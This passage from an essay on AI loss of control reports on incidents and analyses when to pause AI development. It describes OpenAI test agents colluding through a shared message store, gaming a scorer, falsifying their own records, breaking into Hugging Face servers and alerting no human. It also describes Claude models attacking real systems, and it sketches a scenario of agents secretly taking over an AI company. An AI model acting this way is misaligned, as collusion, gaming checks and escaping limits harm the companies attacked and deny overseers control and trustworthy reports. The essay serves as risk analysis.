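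METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in question could not give anyone access to the flag. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages in a store of software that all the agents shared, and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

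Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read about the test online and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the scorer and divided up the work. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. An agent found valid Hugging Face login details exposed online, and other agents found ways into the company's servers. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road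 ahead* (2026), the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test never checked which flaw an agent had used.

### What the break-in adds to the case for sudden loss

The break-in is strong evidence that AI systems can escape their limits, which is one part of the usual story of sudden loss of control. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

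Agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages later that month, and on 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not start shutting the tests down until 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message.

The break-in also shows that hundreds of copies of one AI model do not act as hundreds of independent checks on one another. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single unreleased model. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner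 of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. But METR found only one agent that refused outright to take part, and none that alerted a human.

There is much less evidence of hidden aims. METR found that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people. They did learn to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the records contain examples, but these were small tests that seem to have been aimed at the scorer. On 4 July, earlier agents also crashed the shared software store by sending too much traffic through it, which a system waiting for the right moment to turn on its developers would have had good reason to avoid.

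A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying extremely hard to pass a test, and that communicating, breaking in and covering their tracks all seemed useful for passing it. This explanation is probably right, but it is not very reassuring. MIRI argues that a system doesn't need an exotic goal to start treating human restrictions as obstacles, and passing a test is a very ordinary goal.

The incident is better evidence of what agents can do under pressure than of how often they would do it in everyday use, because the test was unusual. OpenAI had reduced its normal safeguards and asked the agents to hack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have been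 willing to do something worse, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

### Recklessness at Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during similar tests. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as its fictional target. A third model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, though it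 usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. The fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When it reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but generally kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

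If that judgement is right, these cases support an account of sudden loss that differs from the treacherous turn. A reckless system does not wait until it is strong enough to win, so it should cause small accidents long before it can cause an irreversible one. That gives people a chance to learn, but only if they notice the accidents. Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August.

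The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how dangerous the models were. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour seems to have been rare mostly because the circumstances were rare. Two newer models took such action about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They could behave better or worse in a real system.

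Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that such tests were becoming less reliable, partly because models had become better at telling tests from real use.

### How much people use AI at work

The evidence on gradual loss consists mostly of surveys. Gallup regularly asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The February figures below come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and the August figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

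| Share of US employees who say that | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They use AI daily | 13% | 16% |
| They use AI at least a few times a week | 28% | 32% |
| They use AI at least a few times a year | 50% | 53% |
| Their organisation has integrated AI | 41% | 49% |

AI use is clearly spreading, but dependence is a matter of how disruptive it would be to stop. A second survey comes closer to measuring that. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. The estimated time saved was 2.2% of working hours. On that estimate, if generative AI suddenly became unavailable, the average employee would need an extra 53 minutes to finish a 40-hour week's work, a disruption most societies would accept.

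Averages can hide dependence, however. A hospital pharmacy might spend only a few minutes a day on software that checks for dangerous drug combinations, and still be unable to work safely without it. Use is also concentrated in certain industries. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance used AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in the seven industries that used it least. A bank's inability to operate without AI would matter far more than its share of working hours suggests, because many other businesses rely on banks.

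So far, few employees report that AI has changed their organisations deeply. In May, 65% of employees whose organisations had adopted AI told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in their mental effort. These answers suggest that people mostly use AI as a tool within jobs they still know how to do. However, they don't show who makes the decisions, because a manager who approves every recommendation an AI system makes might also report that little has changed.

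### Code and skills

Software companies have gone much further, above all Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported lower shares elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive had put the company's figure at about 30% in April 2025, and a study of public code on GitHub found that AI had written about 29% of American programmers' new Python functions. The gap has probably narrowed since. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that show signs of AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

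These companies would lose a lot by giving up AI. Even if the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic reflects only a doubling of useful output, giving up AI would halve what the company could build while its rivals kept using it. Its engineers presumably still know how to write code themselves. They depend on AI because of competition, as Kulveit and colleagues' theory predicts, and the company would lose much less by stopping if its rivals stopped too.

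Lost skills would be harder to recover from. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres. Experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. If the tool caused the whole drop, skills can fade within months. But the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study also didn't test whether practice would restore the doctors' skill.

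Office work may show a similar pattern. In a survey of 299 employees at British organisations that had introduced AI, daily users were the most likely to report deferring to its answers and finding it hard to do tasks without it. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and people who already struggled with a task may have turned to AI more often. Neither study shows that an institution has lost the ability to work without AI. To show that, researchers would have to take the AI away and see whether the institution could cope.

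### Why the evidence fits both forms

The Hugging Face incident resembles a sudden loss of control on a small scale, but it also shows signs of gradual loss. METR's investigators had too many records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Yet they thought a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

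Anthropic had the same problem. Its wider search covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. In both investigations, people had to rely on AI to find out what AI had done. If that becomes normal, people could lose the ability to supervise AI even if no system tries to take that ability away.

An incident that people catch in time is therefore weak evidence about which form is more likely. Suppose someone considers sudden and gradual loss equally likely. They think there was an 80% chance of seeing an incident like this by now if the world is heading for sudden loss, and a 70% chance if it is heading for gradual loss. After seeing the incident, they should raise their probability of sudden loss from 50% to 53%. These numbers are invented, but any two chances this close together would barely change the odds. The incident should be stronger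 evidence against the view that AI agents cannot escape their limits at all.

The survey data have a different weakness, because they also fit a future in which nobody loses control. Electricity and computers also spread until societies couldn't do without them, but people still decided how to use them. Rising use of AI is a precondition for gradual loss of control, but most of it could be harmless. Narrower evidence is more worrying, such as investigators who can't check an AI system's work or doctors who perform worse without AI help.

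Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. Neither METR nor Anthropic found an AI system pursuing a secret long-term plan against people. This counts against the idea that today's models routinely have such plans, since the agents had many opportunities to reveal them. But it is weaker evidence about future models that are better at hiding their intentions. Gradual loss could also go unnoticed, because people rarely test whether they could give up a system that works well.

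People had clearly not lost control of AI by the end of July. Hugging Face cut off the attackers, and OpenAI stopped its tests, locked away the main model responsible and was able to delay other work.

### What experts think

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some of the report's other statements have dated quickly since February. It said that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, and that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. By July, agents were discovering previously unknown security flaws and running a campaign that lasted for days. This weakens the argument that AI couldn't lead to a loss of control because agents could handle only short tasks, but it has less bearing on doubts about whether AI would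 ever have hostile aims.

Several people at the leading companies are openly worried. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball thinks a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

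These people know the technology unusually well, but they are not a representative sample of experts. People who take the danger seriously are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, while employees of AI companies also have reasons to play it down. Hubinger's figure is far below MIRI's, which is above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. People could lose control of AI and survive, so neither figure is an estimate of loss of control itself.

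It is also unclear from such figures which form of loss an expert has in mind. Ball describes AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble companies or even societies. That could begin with a single escape but take years to become irreversible. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident expects a similar mix of gradual and sudden loss, in which agents secretly establish themselves inside an AI company and draw more capable models into their group. The company keeps handing them more of its work, and governments and armies come to depend on what it produces. The agents seize power only after that. The investigator thought agents could probably take the first step within about six months, and considered the July incident more than half the way from the simple cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover.

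That estimate depends on treating the incident as a step toward loss of control, though nobody knows how much further AI would have to develop to get there. The agents were ambitious and cooperative, but they were trying to get a better test score, and more of the same training may or may not give their successors a lasting interest in power. The scenario does show why a forecast of sudden loss can rest on evidence of gradual loss, since its agents could take over only after people had come to depend on them.

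## When to pause if the loss would be sudden

People who agree that a capability pause has to come before a sudden loss of control disagree about how long before. Some want developers to pause now, while AI is probably too weak to take over. Others would let developers continue until their models are nearly dangerous and then pause.

### The case for pausing early

Nobody knows how strong a model must be before it can take control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model either. They propose a limit slightly below the scale of several models already in use in 2025, because a limit that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would only deprive people of some benefits. They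 also want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research, because a fast takeoff might follow.

Waiting also makes a halt harder to carry out. As algorithms improve, the same amount of training produces a stronger model, so a fixed limit on the scale of training allows models that are more dangerous each year. Chips may also spread to more places, making them harder for inspectors to find.

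Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop rather than slow down to 50. The comparison works well if the danger begins abruptly, as it does in a treacherous turn. But a pause doesn't by itself show where the danger begins, and critics of early pauses doubt that weak models can provide a way to find out.

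The researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further, arguing that leading developers should stop even if their rivals do not. He thinks the danger is great enough to make this rational, and that each developer who stops makes it easier for the next to do so. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), written in August after the Hugging Face break-in, Mowshowitz quotes this view and does not quite accept it, but says he is much less sure than he was two weeks before.

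### The case for pausing late

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

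Amodei uses this argument to support slowing down now, but it could equally support waiting, since researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models. The argument provides no criterion for when to stop waiting, and researchers might learn the most from a model that is already able to take over.

Another reason to wait is that a developer can use up its lead only once. A lead is the time a rival would need to catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, calls slowing down while ahead "burning a lead". Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If it used those six months on today's models, it would have none left next year, when the models might make a pause more necessary. This is a strong argument against pausing alone too early. It is much weaker if rivals also pause, because then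 nobody uses up a lead.

Computing power also accumulates during a pause. If it doubles every six months, a developer that waits a year can restart with four times as much. The developer might then make several steps' worth of progress in one jump, giving people less chance to learn along the way. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Better algorithms can also create one if researchers keep inventing them but cannot use them in training.

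### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Even a pause that every developer obeyed would have a downside. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. As Carlsmith summarises the paper, safe superintelligence could greatly lengthen and improve these people's lives, but some will die waiting for it. For them, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk of dying from something else that year. Bostrom concludes that they should generally accept a slowdown of a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can be true even if the risk from AI starts at 99%, because the speed at which the risk falls matters most.

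As a made-up example, suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and each year of safety research removes a quarter of whatever risk remains. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which justifies the wait because only about 0.75% of people die each year. The eighth year would lower the risk by less than 0.7 points, which is below the death rate, so people alive today should wait seven years.

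| Risk at the start | Share of remaining risk that each year removes | Best length of wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A quarter | 7 years |
| 80% | A quarter | 12 years |
| 20% | Half | 4 years |

A risk four times as high justifies a wait less than twice as long. Faster research shortens the wait because it soon removes most of the risk that research can remove.

Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a "glaring omission". If people care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the downside of a year's delay is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future in that year. He puts this chance at roughly 0.1%. On these assumptions, the best wait in the first row of the table would be 14 years instead of seven. He therefore supports a pause of at least a few years, and possibly a much longer one, in a world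 that could coordinate it perfectly.

But he accepts Bostrom's method and uses it to argue against pausing until someone has formally proved that AI is safe. At some point, another year of waiting would add more risk than it removed. The background risk could also rise during a pause, for example if existing AI made it easier to design pathogens.

Bostrom's argument is mostly about how long a pause should last. But if people will accept only a short pause, its starting date matters all the more.

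### Step hazard and state hazard

Bostrom (2014) distinguished two kinds of danger that apply to AI. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however slowly the advances come. State hazard builds up every month that a model of a given strength is in use. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares them to the dangers of mountaineering, where each stretch of the climb is dangerous and so is each day spent at high altitude.

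Suppose a developer plans five models, each stronger than the last. Training each model adds 4 points of danger (step hazard), and each month of use adds half a point (state hazard). If the developer builds one model a month, step hazard totals 20 points and state hazard 2.5. If it builds one every three months, step hazard is still 20 points, but state hazard rises to 7.5. The slower programme is more dangerous because people are exposed to each model for longer and learn nothing from the extra time.

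A pause has the same drawback. It stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing models stay in use. Safety research can make a pause worthwhile by reducing the danger of everything that comes later.

### Gan's equation

Gan combines these ideas in a model of a single developer during takeoff. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The symbols have the following meanings:

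- *t* is the time in months since AI became able to do all software engineering.
- *F* is capability, which is 0 at that moment and reaches 1 when AI outdoes top experts at virtually every intellectual task.
- *h(F)* is the state hazard per month of using a model with capability *F*, before any safety research.
- *k(F)* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, also before any safety research.
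- *dF/dt* is the capability gained per month, so *k(F)·dF/dt* is the step hazard per month.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the hazard that remains. With no knowledge the fraction is 1. When *S* is ln 2, or about 0.69, the fraction is one half.

During a full pause, dF/dt is zero and the step hazard disappears. The state hazard *h(F)* remains, but it shrinks as *S* grows.

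The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe would strike if it had not struck already. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. This means e^(−H) is 0.25, so *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39.

In Gan's scenario, AI improves slowly for about a year and then covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the cumulative hazard occurs. A developer that stops at month 15 has therefore faced only a quarter of the hazard, about 0.35, but that is still a 29% risk of catastrophe, since 1 − e^(−0.35) is about 0.29. The danger continues during the pause because the model in use still has a state hazard of about 0.05 a month, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe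 in the first month.

### When a year's pause does the most good

Suppose the developer stops capability research for 12 months, moves that computing power into safety research, and then resumes its original path at the original speed. In Gan's scenario, the knowledge from that year reduces every later hazard to about a ninth of what it would have been without the pause. Gan calculates the total risk for a pause at the start, and the same equations give the total risk for later pauses.

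| Pause begins | Risk already incurred | Total risk by the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0% | 15% |
| Month 6 | 4% | 19% |
| Month 12 | 15% | 31% |
| Month 15 | 29% | 50% |
| Never | – | 75% |

An early pause works better partly because what is learned during it makes more of the remaining development safer. Waiting with a weak model is also safer than waiting with a strong one. The cumulative hazard rises by about 0.25 during a pause at month 15, compared with 0.01 during a pause at the start.

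The table assumes that research on a weak model is as useful as research on a strong one. Advocates of a late pause dispute this, so Gan also tries other assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, an immediate pause is still best. If instead half of the knowledge becomes useless as models change, the best time to start is month 2, but waiting until then barely improves the result. If both are true, the best time to start is month 9, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

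So the case for a late pause depends both on researchers learning much more from stronger models and on early lessons going out of date. Both could well be true, but in this comparison, pausing too early does less harm than pausing too late. An immediate pause adds 3 percentage points to the risk if month 9 would have been best. Waiting until month 9 adds about 9 points if an immediate pause would have been best, because the risk is then 24% instead of 15%.

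The developer in Gan's scenario also knows exactly which month it is, which nobody will know in reality. Someone who aims to pause in month 12 but misjudges AI's progress by three months could face the 50% risk in the fourth row instead of the 31% in the third. The same error near the start would make little difference. The uncertainty that Scher and colleagues emphasise therefore favours an early pause even if the danger comes late.

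Gan's results on computing power are more mixed. A developer that waits a year has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. If it still uses half, it moves faster than it would have without the pause. In Gan's equations, moving faster can even reduce risk, because people spend less time exposed to each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start would lower the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learned anything from safety research.

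That last result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, for instance because testers can no longer keep up, the rush after a pause could make things worse. This is a good reason to limit how fast developers may resume, but a weaker reason to delay the pause, since computing power also accumulates during a late pause.

### Ceilings, deadlines and earlier breaches

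A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling, which limits the hazard in any month, and a deadline, which limits how late each level of capability may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% a month for each company as an example. Gan uses a slightly looser ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 0.049 in total, with a deadline of 12 months.

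It may be impossible to keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all of the developer's computing power, each halving would take nearly three months, so the work would take at least 17 months. The developer has 30 months, counting the 18 that takeoff lasts at full speed and the 12 that the deadline allows. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can keep both promises.

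Gan finds a schedule that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer does only safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety research. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. If the regulator can be confident that safety research is more productive than that, a less drastic version is much less disruptive for customers. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any schedule would work.

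A late pause cannot repair an earlier breach of the ceiling. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling shortly after month 13. If the developer pauses at month 15, its research makes later models safer, but e^(−S) reduces only the hazard still to come, not the danger above the promised limit that people already faced for nearly two months. A factory that pollutes a river too much in March might make up for it by polluting less in April, but humans who lose control of AI in March cannot make up for it by reducing the hazard in April.

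A pause can also start too early to meet the ceiling. Suppose again that safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, and that the regulator raises the ceiling to 0.15 a month. A year's pause then satisfies both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers learn too little of lasting use if it starts earlier, and it comes too late to prevent a breach if it starts later. At Gan's original ceiling, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

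A ceiling on the monthly hazard also does not guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's better schedules are much safer because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### How far to trust these numbers

Gan's inputs are judgements, mostly from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from a judgement that one kind of regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a year's pause. Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Samotsvety Forecasting gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5–10%.

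A lower total risk changes how much is at stake more than it changes when to pause. If the total risk were 25% instead of 75%, with the same pattern over time, a developer that stopped at month 15 would have faced a risk of about 7% instead of 29%. The pattern is also an assumption, and it favours waiting. If the hazard behind the 75% total were spread evenly over the 18 months, the developer would have faced a 69% risk by month 15.

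The model also covers only loss of control caused by misalignment. People who slowly hand over their decisions to AI that does what they ask would face no hazard in Gan's equation, however dependent they became. Gan assumes that the catastrophe can happen only during takeoff and that the danger ends once AI has surpassed human experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can then help align its successors. If the danger continued, safety knowledge from a late pause would be worth more. The model has only one developer, which always obeys the rules, and represents a rival only as a deadline. Gan covers agreements between countries in a separate paper.

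The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence. The reasoning behind them is more reliable because it needs only a few plausible assumptions: stronger models are more dangerous to live with, safety knowledge mostly carries over from one model to the next, and that knowledge protects people only after it is gained. Carlsmith would add that people shouldn't count on a single pause to get everything right. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission to continue.

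### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have more time to align the model better and protect it from theft. He says that no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

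The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median effect of 2 to 3 days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it can keep finding improvements while pretraining is paused. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for later stages of their training. Another thought that someone at Anthropic would expose such a trick.

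Gan's scenario roughly illustrates the difference between delaying a training run and stopping capability research. If the developer stopped capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff and moved the computing power into safety research, the risk would fall from 75% to about 66%. A stop of 2 to 3 days would lower it by about half a percentage point. Neither figure applies directly to Anthropic's decision, because the company has rivals and AI has not yet reached the start of Gan's takeoff. The delay may also have benefits besides the extra time. For example, better protection against theft would help Anthropic keep its lead for a later pause.

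### A wait before each model joins the research

Amodei also wants a law requiring a waiting period for each model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use the model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

Both estimates below use the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland estimates the delay in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, while Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay in reaching superintelligence.

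| Waiting period | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays add up because each model would start helping to build its successor later. They remain modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland generously assumed that the 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, the resulting delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström concludes that the slowdown is small, like a car going from 90 km/h to 85 rather than to 50.

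Gan's results suggest that a wait of this kind is also less dependable than an early pause. Gan studies a much stricter rule, under which researchers must use AI models from 21 months earlier. The rule slows progress most when AI is improving fastest, so people spend more time with the most dangerous models. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect ranges from a 36-point fall in risk to a 12-point rise, while an early year of safety research always lowers the risk, by 21 to 68 points. A wait of two or three months would have a smaller effect in either direction.

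However, Gan's equation leaves out what testers might discover during the wait, which could be the main benefit of waiting. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond observes that slow human work used to leave gaps between models, which gave people time to examine each new one and adapt. A waiting period would restore some of that time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version that lets training continue but lets developers use the new model only for safety tests. This avoids building up an algorithmic overhang, and an auditor could allow an exception in an emergency. annawang expects the period to grow because some faults, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take longer to appear. Two weeks is probably too short for these, since OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised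 messages for about eight weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei favours slowing AI development but not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He also believes developers can make AI safe. Lifland agrees with many of his proposals but wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The country would use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

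Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than any American lead. If so, a slowdown by the United States alone cannot be enough. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, an American slowdown alone might be just long enough. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the leading American developers stopped.

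If the loss would be sudden, the case for an early pause is stronger than the case for a late one, provided that the pause also binds the closest rivals or the pausing country can keep enough of its lead for later. Otherwise, an early pause could use up the only time available on models that turn out not to matter. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but a system planning a treacherous turn would hide the evidence for that belief until stopping no longer worked.

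## When to pause if the loss would be gradual or the type is unknown

In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of takeoff, so a developer at least knows to begin a pause before then. When loss of control is gradual, there is no such date, because people hand over one task at a time to AI, usually for a good reason. By the time they can see they have handed over too much, it is hard to take back.

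A small example is Diella, an AI system in Albania that began as a chatbot helping citizens use government services online. The government later made it a minister, and it has addressed parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a post by one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists the appointment among developments worth watching. The ministerial title may be mostly symbolic. Still, nobody would have called for a pause over a helpful chatbot, and it is hard to say which later step would justify one.

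### Collingridge's dilemma

The historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and people can still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

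Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but change is hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that technologies become entrenched as they grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. Profit can also entrench a technology, as in Kokotajlo's example of modest AI systems that earn too much for anyone to restrain them.

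Collingridge's answer was to rely less on prediction and to make decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. For the grid company, this would mean keeping enough engineers to balance the grid by hand, and having them practise. Under gradual loss, each function therefore has its own deadline. The company has to act before its last capable engineers retire, whatever the rest of the country is doing.

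Some handovers to AI are much harder to undo than others. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to change. A railway that rebuilt its signalling around AI would probably have all four, while an office that drafts letters with a chatbot has none and could stop tomorrow.

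Collingridge also noticed that a forecast can create the dependence it predicts. Energy planners expected demand to grow and expanded supply just in case, and consumers then adjusted to the extra supply. He called this the hedging circle. A health ministry could create one by training fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans in ten years. By then, it would have to use the AI because it would have too few radiologists.

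Croy objects that keeping a decision reversible costs money, and that nobody can know how much to spend without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. If prediction were impossible, people would have no more reason to pick the flexible option than any other. His logic is right, but people can usually predict something. As he points out, they could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the ordinary car in 1908. His own suggestion, more modest than Collingridge's, is to always keep some reversible options among those in development. For example, a country could let most of its hospitals rely on AI while a few kept working without it. Those few would preserve the skills and give the others a basis for comparison.

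### What a capability pause leaves running

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". State hazard would therefore continue during such a pause, and dependence on AI could keep growing.

Suppose that 30% of a country's key functions, such as payments, tax collection and hospital scheduling, already depend on AI, and that 5% of the rest shift to it each month. If developers stop building stronger models for 12 months but the shift continues at the same rate, the share of functions that can do without AI falls from 70% to 0.70 × 0.95¹², or about 38%. The share that depends on AI passes one half in the seventh month and reaches about 62% by the end of the pause.

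These numbers are invented, and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| During the 12 months | Share dependent on AI at the end |
|---|---|
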